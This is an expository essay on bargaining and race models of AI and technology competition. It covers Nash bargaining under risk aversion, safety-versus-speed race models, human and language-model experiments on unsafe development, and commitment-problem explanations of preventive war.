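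More resolve may not help a state. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) found inconsistencies in earlier accounts of resolve and critical risk, and tried to give both concepts better foundations in game theory. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) found that when both sides are uncertain about each other, the more resolute state may lose. Greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail and leave it worse off on average. Powell's 2003 model fits the usual view better, since a more resolute state bids more and a state gains from being thought resolute. Schram and Kenkel's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* also finds that, broadly, more resolute actors take greater risks and do better.

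*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) observes that military strength plays almost no role in these standard models of brinkmanship, largely by assumption, although decision-makers in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. This omission is serious for a technology race because the leader's power may be growing during the crisis.

### The Nash bargaining solution

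Risk limits identify who should concede next, but not directly where the bargaining ends. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, notes that Harsanyi solved this problem by showing that Zeuthen's theory leads to the same settlement as a theory by the mathematician John Nash. Let d be what each side gets if they fail to agree, which economists call the *disagreement point*. Nash's solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

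(u₁(agreement) − u₁(d)) × (u₂(agreement) − u₂(d)).

Set each side's utility from disagreement at zero, and suppose that the leader's offer gives the two sides utilities a₁ and a₂ while the laggard's offer gives them b₁ and b₂. The leader has the higher limit when (a₁ − b₁)/a₁ > (b₂ − a₂)/b₂, which simplifies to a₁a₂ > b₁b₂. A side that concedes to get the higher limit must therefore make an offer with a larger product of utilities than the other side's offer, and the concessions stop when no offer has a larger product.

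Nash reached the same formula in 1950 without describing the bargaining process. As Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, he required four things of a reasonable settlement. No other agreement should be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions should get the same utility. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the settlement, and neither should changing the units of either side's utility. Only the product formula satisfies all four.

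When both sides have the same utility function and a disaster returns both to 1 unit, Nash's solution is 1,000 each at every value of γ, so greater risk aversion on both sides does not by itself lead to a worse deal for the leader. The leader has to move from 1,800 to 1,000 because the laggard has the higher risk limit, but a laggard with nine times the leader's limit gets no more than one with 1.8 times.

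A difference in risk aversion changes the deal enormously. Suppose that the laggard is risk-neutral and everything else stays the same.

| Leader's utility | Leader gets | Laggard gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic | 298 | 1,702 |
| γ = 2 | 45 | 1,955 |

At γ = 2, the leader settles for about 2% of a prize it was about to win. The same logic favors the leader when the laggard is more risk-averse. If the leader is risk-neutral and the laggard has logarithmic utility, the leader gets 1,702.

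These are examples of a theorem that Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 and that Rausser and Simon (2016) restate in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. If one bargainer is more risk-averse than another about every possible gamble, any opponent does better against the more risk-averse one. The theorem also holds for a solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each side the same fraction of the highest utility it could have hoped for. That solution gives the leader with logarithmic utility slightly more, about 415.

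The reason is that a more risk-averse bargainer gains less from asking for slightly more, relative to what it already stands to lose. At a Nash settlement, with the utility of disagreement again set to zero, the proportional gain in utility from one more unit, u′(x)/u(x), is the same for both sides. Making a bargainer more risk-averse changes its utility from u to k(u), where k starts at zero and rises ever more slowly. Its proportional gain becomes k′(u)u′/k(u), which is smaller than before because k(u) is greater than u × k′(u). The two sides' proportional gains are then no longer equal at the old settlement, and the product of their utilities rises if this bargainer gives something up.

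### Fear of disaster and indifference to more

The theorem requires a bargainer to be more risk-averse about *every* gamble. Rausser and Simon construct bargainers who are more risk-averse about nearly every gamble except those that could end in a breakdown of talks or something about as bad. They show that such a bargainer can be tougher than the less risk-averse one against every opponent. In Nash's theory, the result depends on aversion to gambles that could end badly and has no reliable connection with aversion to gambles among good outcomes.

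The first two premises of the argument for the leader's vulnerability are separate, as an example shows. A leader that values every unit equally up to 1,000 and puts no value on anything beyond that wouldn't run any risk to go from 1,000 to 1,800, whereas a leader with logarithmic utility would. Against a risk-neutral laggard, however, the first leader gets 1,000 and the one with logarithmic utility gets 298.

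The two leaders differ once the laggard demands more than half. To avoid going from 1,000 down to 500, the leader whose utility is flat at the top would accept up to a 50% chance of disaster, while the leader with logarithmic utility would accept only up to 10%. So premise 1 explains why a leader would give up the last part of the prize, but not why it would give up more. To give up more, the leader has to fear disaster more than its rival does, in proportion to what it is defending.

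Volij and Winter raise a more basic question about the theorem, which is why two people's attitudes to risk should affect how they divide a dollar when the agreement contains no risk. Roth suggested that the bargainers face "strategic risk", because neither knows what the other will do and the talks might fail. But Nash's model doesn't include the probability that talks fail, so it can't be used to work out how that probability affects the deal.

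Menahem Yaari's rank-dependent theory separates a dislike of risk from the diminishing marginal value of money. In this theory, every unit of money counts equally, and caution affects only the weights on outcomes. If both sides are cautious in this way and each is certain to get nothing if they fail to agree, greater caution does not change Nash's solution. If both like risk, the one who comes to like it more does worse, which is the reverse of the usual theorem. The effect in the 1981 theorem therefore comes from diminishing marginal value, not from a dislike of risk as such.

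That result doesn't show that pure caution is harmless in a race. Volij and Winter also examine a game in which the players take turns making offers and the talks may break down at any time, and the predictions for that game are very different. A race with a real chance of disaster looks more like that game than like two people calmly dividing a dollar.

### When the agreement is risky too

In the cases so far, the only danger has come from failing to agree. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that could leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player then needs better terms to compensate for the risk before it will sign, so risk aversion can become an advantage.

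This could easily happen with a dangerous technology. Suppose that if the talks fail, both sides stop and keep 100 units each. If they agree, they finish the technology together and divide 2,000 units, but there is a small chance of an accident that leaves each with 1. The laggard is risk-neutral and the leader has γ = 2. A risk-neutral leader would get 1,000 units in every case.

| Chance of an accident | Cautious leader gets |
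|---|---|
| 0 | 436 |
| 0.5% | 615 |
| 0.8% | 971 |
| 0.9% | 1,372 |
| 1% or more | no agreement |

If the technology is perfectly safe, the cautious leader gets less than half of what it could have had. When the chance of an accident is just over 0.8%, it begins to do better than a risk-neutral leader would, because it really would walk away from a mediocre offer and the laggard has to offer it a larger share to keep it in the project. At 1%, the leader is too cautious to accept any share, so there is no deal and both sides lose the whole prize.

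In this example, the leader's caution gives it an advantage only because the project can't go ahead without it. If the laggard would carry on alone and cause the same accident, refusing to sign wouldn't protect the leader, and the advantage would disappear.

Uncertainty can also reverse the usual theorem that a player's risk aversion helps its opponent. The economist Martin Osborne studied a simple bargaining model in which the players don't fully know each other's attitudes to risk. The model is related to a "war of attrition", in which each player waits for the other to give in. When one player becomes more risk-averse, its opponent may end up worse off, so a player may even want to appear more risk-averse than it is. In Powell's 2003 model, by contrast, a state gains when others think it more resolute, so whether a leader should hide its caution depends heavily on which model is right.

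### When the leader would win the fight

Regardless of risk attitudes, the running example also favors the laggard by assuming that failed bargaining would ruin both sides equally. A leader close to finishing a powerful technology might instead expect to win if bargaining failed and the two sides fought.

Suppose that the whole prize is worth 1 and that failure means a fight for all of it, which the leader wins with probability 0.8. The loser gets nothing. This is close to Fearon's bargaining model of war, in which each side compares an offer with what it expects from fighting. Logarithmic utility would make any chance of losing infinitely bad, so the milder square-root utility (γ = ½) is more useful here.

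If both sides are risk-neutral, the fight is worth 0.8 of the prize to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. These values add up to the whole prize, so the only deal both would accept gives the leader 0.8. The laggard cannot bargain the leader down to half, because the leader has no reason to accept less than it expects from fighting.

If both sides have square-root utility, both dislike the gamble. To avoid it, the leader would accept anything above 0.64 and the laggard anything above 0.04. Both are now easier to satisfy, and Nash's solution gives the leader about 0.82, slightly more than before. For any shared γ between 0 and 1, the leader's share stays between about 0.80 and 0.82, so making both sides more risk-averse doesn't weaken the leader here.

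If only the leader has square-root utility, it still accepts any share above 0.64, but the laggard now insists on at least 0.2, so the leader's share falls to about 0.72. Caution about probabilities alone has the same effect when failing to agree means a gamble. A leader that values every unit equally but treats its 80% chance of winning as 64% also gets 0.72 against a risk-neutral laggard.

Real conflicts may fall between a winnable fight and mutual ruin. The next table, which shows the leader's share under Nash's solution, adds a case in which half of all fights destroy the prize and the leader wins 80% of the rest.

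| If the talks fail | Both risk-neutral | Both square-root | Only leader square-root | Only laggard square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sides fight for the prize | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| They fight, and half of all fights destroy it | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Neither side gets anything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Making both sides equally risk-averse never changes the leader's share by more than about 0.02. Making only the leader risk-averse lowers its share by between 0.08 and 0.17. The share falls by between 0.22 and 0.39 when failing to reach a deal means ruin for both sides instead of a fight the leader would probably win. The laggard's bargaining power depends mainly on what would happen without a deal, and then on whether the leader is more risk-averse than the laggard. If both are equally risk-averse and the laggard can threaten nothing worse than a fight it would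 probably lose, it gains little from the leader's fear of risk.

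## When a cautious leader is overtaken

In the last bargaining examples, an 80% chance of winning a fight protected the leader. A leader that slows down to be safe may lose that protection, because a less careful rival can then finish first. Race models differ on when this happens. In one of the earliest models of an AI race, the leader never lets a rival pass, however much it fears a disaster.

### Cutting corners just enough

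*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

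Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is its AI's chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader sets its safety to Δ/e, or to complete safety if Δ/e is above 1, and wins. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster. If e is only 0.25, the risk is 20%.

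The payoffs in this model contain no curvature, because each outcome has a fixed value and the teams maximise the average. But e is also a risk limit in the sense of the previous section, as it is the highest chance of disaster that a team would accept rather than let its rival win safely. In the running example, suppose that the winner gets 1,800, the loser gets 200, and a disaster leaves both with 1. Then e is 0.89 if both sides are risk-neutral, 0.29 if they have logarithmic utility and 0.004 if γ = 2. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster in these three cases is 78%, 32% and zero. So if both sides become more risk-averse, the leader can take more precautions and still win.

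If only the leader becomes more risk-averse, nothing changes. The limit Δ/e comes from the laggard's willingness to take risks, so it uses the laggard's e. A more risk-averse leader also has no reason to concede. It can always win with a higher level of safety than the laggard would, so conceding would only give the technology to a less careful developer.

What the teams know also affects the danger. With two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

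| What each team knows | Maximum 2, e = 1 | Maximum 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When every team's capability is public, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind. Both situations are therefore more dangerous than one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. When enmity between teams is low, however, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private.

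### Races that depend partly on luck

The highest score always wins in that model, which makes it easy for the leader to protect its lead. Real research is less predictable. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* keeps the same choice between speed and safety but lets luck affect the result. If one side's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)).

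In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. When m is very large, the results are the same as in the earlier model. When m is small, cutting corners adds little to a side's chance of winning, so both sides are more careful. A leader can then lose by chance even if it has made no mistake.

It also changes the effect of information. In one numerical case with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a race is hopeless outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. The paper's historical cases include the space race, which it treats as close and public. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. By contrast,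 Argentina and Brazil are technically able to build nuclear weapons but publicly trail the nuclear powers by a long way, and have chosen not to race.

### The leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues also let luck affect who wins, but they give each state only two choices. It can pause, which removes the risk of catastrophe from its own project, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win, so "pause" means something closer to careful development than a complete stop.

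A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. If the laggard pauses, the leader prefers to pause too when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 85%, and P(lose) is the leader's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. B is the advantage a state gets from racing while the other pauses, and it equals 0.15 divided by σ, a measure of how uncertain the technology is. A larger lead lowers P(lose), so the leader needs less fear of catastrophe to pause.

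With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses if C is at least roughly 5.2 × P(lose) − 1. In an even race, that threshold is 1.59. With a 90% chance of winning, the leader pauses even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat. But if the laggard races, the condition becomes C ≥ 19.7 × P(lose) − 1, so the leader needs a much stronger reason to pause.

The same two conditions apply to the laggard, with its own chance of losing in place of the leader's. Together, the two states' conditions produce four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust each state will pause if it expects the other to, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table applies the conditions to an even race and to one in which the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice.

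| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Even race | Leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.97 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 0.97 to 1.59 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.59 to 3.66 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.66 to 8.86 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.86 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard takes risks, because the same fear of catastrophe affects them differently. The leader will probably win without taking risks. The laggard will probably lose unless it takes them, and its recklessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, which is unlikely. With these numbers, Subversion requires the leader to have at least a 79% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. A leader with a 90% chance lowers it to 67% by pausing, which also cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. The leader usually remains the favourite, so being "overtaken"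 here means accepting a higher risk of defeat, about one in three in this example.

Some of that loss arises because the model allows only two choices. If the leader could choose any level of safety while the laggard raced, then at C = 2 it would do best by accepting a risk of about 4%, which would give it a 75% chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option in later work and expect it to be rational under very specific conditions. The more finely a leader can adjust its precautions, the more it resembles the leader in the 2013 model, which gives up safety a little at a time and keeps its lead.

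### Is a high cost of catastrophe the same as risk aversion?

C measures how bad catastrophe is compared with the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues set it directly, without a utility curve, but a curve can supply it. When W = 1,

C = (u(losing) − u(disaster)) / (u(winning) − u(losing)).

With payoffs of 1,800, 200 and 1, C is 0.12 if the side is risk-neutral, 2.4 if it has logarithmic utility and 224 if γ = 2. Risk aversion reduces the difference in utility between 200 and 1,800 much more than the difference between 1 and 200, so catastrophe counts for more even though the payoffs are the same.

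C can also be high for reasons unrelated to risk aversion. A risk-neutral government that considers human extinction a thousand times worse than defeat has a very high C. In this model, it would make the same choices as a very risk-averse government facing a milder disaster. Nobody could therefore distinguish the two explanations using this model or just by watching a leader pause.

For the leader with a 90% chance, these values of C imply that both sides race if they are risk-neutral. If both have logarithmic utility, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If both have γ = 2, they both pause. So when the two sides have the same attitude to risk, moderate caution exposes the leader to being overtaken, but strong caution protects it because the laggard pauses too.

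The leader does worst when it is cautious and the laggard isn't. Suppose the two are level, the laggard is risk-neutral, and the leader has γ = 2. The leader pauses, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 18%. Since the reckless laggard now wins most of the time, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. A leader with logarithmic utility in the same position would race, because it doesn't fear disaster enough to give up so much of its chance of winning for so little extra safety.

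### When a laggard gambles

In Subversion, a larger lead makes the laggard more willing to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, states can wait until they understand a technology better or use it early at greater risk, and the laggard cuts corners only when it is close behind and hostility is strong. The authors compare this to a running race, in which someone far behind gives up but someone a little closer knows that cheating might still work.

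The two models differ on whether a failed attempt can be dangerous. Roussel and colleagues count only the winner's risk, so a laggard with almost no chance of winning also has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and it risks little by racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an attempt to use an immature technology can cause a disaster even if it was unlikely to succeed, so a weak laggard takes on most of the danger for very little chance of winning.

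Suppose the laggard has one last attempt before the leader wins safely. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is more than C times its chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster is 15%, a risk-neutral laggard with the payoffs used above would try with a success chance of only 1.9%. With logarithmic utility it would need 36%, and at γ = 2 it would never try. A leader deciding whether it can safely slow down therefore needs to know how dangerous its rivals' failures would be, as well as how likely they are to succeed.

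*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls once the two sides are level, because the laggard no longer needs to cut corners. In that situation, a cautious leader might reduce the danger by letting its rival catch up, but it would give up its lead. Making the technology safer might not reduce the danger either, because states may respond by using riskier versions than they would have used before.

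### Whether rivals slow down too

A leader might hope that its restraint will slow the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tests this with a model of three equal labs racing through the period in which AI systems begin to automate AI research. Each lab divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, safety work and serving customers. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

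In the main case, each lab devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule binding all three labs would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts that share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

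Rivals slow down somewhat, but under Gan's formulas the restrained lab would still finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. A milder cut, to a 5% research share, would lower its chance to about 15% and the risk of catastrophe to 65%.

Even the direction of the rivals' response is uncertain. If one lab makes a small cut, the others slow down when the prize is large compared with the value that every surviving lab keeps, and speed up when it is small. The main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so the rivals don't react to a small cut and respond only to larger ones.

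Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median figures of 5 to 10%. The labs start out equal, so the results show what happens when one of several equals holds back, rather than a clear leader. A leader with a large enough head start could slow down for a while and still finish first. But three equal labs may resemble the AI industry better than one leader and one laggard, and a lab with two rivals has to worry about the less cautious of them.

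### Caution and effort

Roussel and colleagues, Gan and *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* all use versions of a logistic formula from the economist Jack Hirshleifer to turn a lead into a chance of winning. Economists call a formula that does this a *contest success function*. In Hirshleifer's, only the difference between the contestants matters. Another common one makes each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort.

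Hirshleifer also described a "paradox of power", in which the poorer side in a conflict improves its position relative to the richer one. Suppose two sides have 60 and 40 units. Each divides its units between fighting and production, and they then share everything produced in proportion to their fighting effort. Both do best by putting 25 units into fighting, which is 42% of the richer side's units and 63% of the poorer side's. Each ends up with half of the remaining 50. A laggard may therefore match a richer leader's effort, because it gives up less by neglecting everything else. Under these rules, though, the poorer side can't match the richer one's effort if it starts with less than a quarter of the total.

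Neither side in that example is risk-averse. Gan, citing 1995 work by Skaperdas and Gan, notes that risk attitudes affect both effort and the chance of winning, and that the direction of the effect depends on liability, or who bears the costs of losing. Two small examples show that the effect can go either way. In both, a cautious contestant competes with a risk-neutral one for a prize of 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

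In one contest, the winner pays for its effort out of the prize and the loser ends up with nothing, however much it spent. If the cautious side has square-root utility, it spends about 47 to its rival's 36 and wins 56% of the time. Spending more leaves it with less if it wins, but it cares more about avoiding defeat than about keeping those last units. In another contest, each side starts with 50 and must pay for its effort even if it loses. A cautious side with logarithmic utility spends about 16 to its rival's 24 and wins 40% of the time, because heavy spending would hurt it most after a defeat.

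A risk-averse leader works harder if defeat would be ruinous whatever it did. It holds back when its effort adds to the damage it fears, as in a race where speed makes a shared catastrophe more likely.

### How people and language models play

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* directly tests whether being ahead makes people careful. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last.

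Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe. A winner that had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the treatment.

The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found almost no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). When the maximum was 10%, people played Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, according to the main statistical tables, although a figure caption gives the opposite direction. Participants' risk preferences, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, failed to predict Unsafe play. If anything, people who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less often.

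The rival's behaviour mattered more. When the players were level and both had been playing Safe, a rival's switch to Unsafe raised the odds that a participant would play Unsafe in the next round by 80 to 90%. The effect of being ahead is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect wasn't significant in a similar one (p = 0.113). Being ahead no longer made participants more careful if they had just played Unsafe themselves. The experimenters had not planned these comparisons in advance.

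The game also gives laggards an unusually good reason to take risks. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can play Unsafe without fearing one. Roussel and colleagues' model likewise assumes that only the winner's recklessness is dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not. Because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, the experiment is weak evidence about leaders who fear a catastrophe caused by someone else.

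Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for the human participants. GPT-5-nano's choices seemed to depend mainly on the distance between the players, while Claude Sonnet 5's, like the humans', seemed to depend mainly on the opponent's last move.

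In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was more cautious in first place than in last, choosing Unsafe in 20% of its decisions compared with 33%. When the prompt gave it the personality of a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Assigning the model an attitude to risk therefore changed its play substantially, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had no clear effect on how they played.

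These results may reflect the wording of the prompts more than any strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. If a model can't tell whether it is ahead, we can't interpret its choices as those of a leader.

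### Knowing who is ahead

Both Roussel and colleagues and *Safety Not Guaranteed* assume that the two states can see which is ahead. If the lead changes hands often, a company that is careful while ahead may become reckless a few months later, so its caution depends on its position and is weak evidence of its character. Even a clear lead may be worth less than it seems. In Gan's main case, a lab that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, partly because customers can switch to a later product.

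Leaders can also misjudge their position. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four, as *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* recounts. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

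Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the size of the gap to make it easier for both sides to pause, as it does in the 2013 model. In the missile race, it had the opposite effect. The United States was ahead but thought it was behind, so it took the risks a laggard would take.

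## When rivals would attack the leader

The United States answered the supposed missile gap by building missiles faster. A laggard that can't catch up that way could instead attack the leader before it finishes. Political scientists have studied such attacks for decades, and much of their work starts with the puzzle of why rational states fight at all.

### Why states usually have a deal to prefer

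Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war always causes losses. If both sides know this, they could agree beforehand to roughly the division a war would produce and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents such a deal.

In one of Fearon's examples, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The war is worth $30 on average to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

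Let p be the leader's chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and let the war cost the leader a and the laggard b. If both are risk-neutral, the leader prefers peace when its share of the prize is above p − a, and the laggard prefers peace when the leader's share is below p + b. The shares between these limits form the *bargaining range*, whose width is a + b whatever the value of p. A stronger leader can demand a larger share, but its strength alone gives the laggard no reason to attack.

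Risk aversion on both sides widens the range of deals that both prefer to war, because each will accept less than the average result of a war to avoid the gamble. Some such deals would exist even if fighting did no damage and used no resources. On this account, risk-averse states should fight less.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that some deal is better than war even without those assumptions. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. But it would be difficult to make the loser accept the result, since it is hard to imagine a state giving up a technology that would let it dominate the world because it lost a lottery.

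Deals can also fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If each side in the $100 example were sure of victory, each would expect $80 from fighting and no split would satisfy both. Talking may not help, since states gain from exaggerating their strength and hiding their weaknesses. But better information doesn't always bring peace. As Powell notes, Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. A laggard that learns exactly how far ahead the leader is might also become more willing to fight.

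### A promise that the leader cannot make

Two sides may fight if power is about to shift between them, even if they agree about everything. In a shortened version of Fearon's model, with numbers chosen for illustration, a leader and a laggard divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war gives the winner the whole prize from then on and reduces each side's utility by 0.1, once. The laggard's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now but will be only 0.1 after the leader's technology matures.

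If the laggard fights now, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the laggard, so the leader can safely keep everything. Waiting therefore brings the laggard at most 1, so it attacks.

Both sides could do better than this. If the laggard received 60% of the prize in both periods, it would get 1.2 instead of 1.1, and the leader would get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it can expect from war. The leader would willingly accept this agreement, but it would gain by breaking it in the second period, when the laggard could no longer do anything about it. This *commitment problem* can lead to war even though neither side misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake.

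If the laggard's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, a war in the second period would be worth 0.3 to it, so the leader would have to leave it at least that much. The laggard could then get up to 1.3 by waiting, and the leader can prevent an attack by giving it 0.8 of the prize now and 0.3 later. In this example, the laggard attacks only if its later chance of winning will be below 0.2.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

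When the periods go on for ever, much smaller shifts can cause war. Let δ be the value of next period's prize relative to this period's, and let the leader's chance of winning rise from p₁ to p₂. In Fearon's model, the laggard attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is the cost of war to the laggard. With δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.4 and c = 0.1, it attacks if the leader's chance will rise above about 45%. The laggard pays for the war once but would live with the worse bargain for ever.

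Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are very patient, the laggard attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize and 43 points if it destroys three-tenths. A laggard with a 60% chance of winning would never attack if war destroyed more than 37.5% of the prize, because the threshold would be above 60 points and its chance can't fall by more than that.

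The results also depend on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model the leader makes them, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting, but in Powell's version the laggard makes them. If the laggard made the offer in the second period of the two-period case, it would offer the leader 0.8, the leader's expected payoff from war, and keep 0.2. The laggard could then get up to 1.2 by waiting, so it would not attack even though its chance of winning falls to 0.1.

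Powell shows that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. A slow shift leaves time to adjust the terms. This complicates the argument that caution makes a leader vulnerable, because slowing down may also give rivals less reason to attack.

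### Where risk aversion makes a difference

In the two-period case, the laggard does better by fighting now than by waiting, whether it is risk-neutral or very risk-averse. Getting nothing in a period has a utility of 0, and getting the whole prize has a utility of 1. A war can end only in one of these two results, and its cost is already measured in utility, so fighting now is worth 1.1 regardless of how the laggard values shares in between. Waiting is worth at most 1.0, because the laggard can get at most 1 in the first period, and in the second the leader leaves it exactly the utility it could expect from fighting, which is 0.

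The curve does affect how much the leader must concede to avoid war. When the laggard's chance falls only to 0.4, the leader must leave it a utility of 0.3 in the second period. That takes 30% of the prize if the laggard is risk-neutral and only 9% if it has square-root utility. Making the leader more risk-averse doesn't prevent the attack in the original case either. The leader can already offer the whole first-period prize, and fearing war more would not make its promise about the second period more believable.

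Risk aversion matters once the laggard can expect an outcome between getting everything and getting nothing. In the running example, an unopposed leader leaves the laggard with 200 units. Suppose the laggard could instead attack, ending with 1,800 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the attack to be worthwhile, including cases where the leader leaves the laggard less than 200.

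| If it waits, the laggard gets | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 31% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 9% | 50% |

Strong risk aversion in a laggard protects the leader if the laggard expects a comfortable second place, because it won't risk that position to try for first. But if the laggard expects to end up no better off by holding back than it would after a failed attack, any chance of success makes attacking worthwhile, whatever its attitude to risk.

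The effect reverses when the laggard attacks to remove a danger. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of stopping the technology permanently, which leaves the laggard with 100 units, and a 20% chance of failing, which leaves it with 1. If the laggard waits, the leader will either leave it 200 units or crush it, reducing it to 1. A risk-neutral laggard strikes if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 60%. This threshold falls to about 30% with logarithmic utility and about 20% at γ = 2. A very cautious laggard cares little about the difference between 100 and 200 units, so it chooses the option less likely to leave it with 1.

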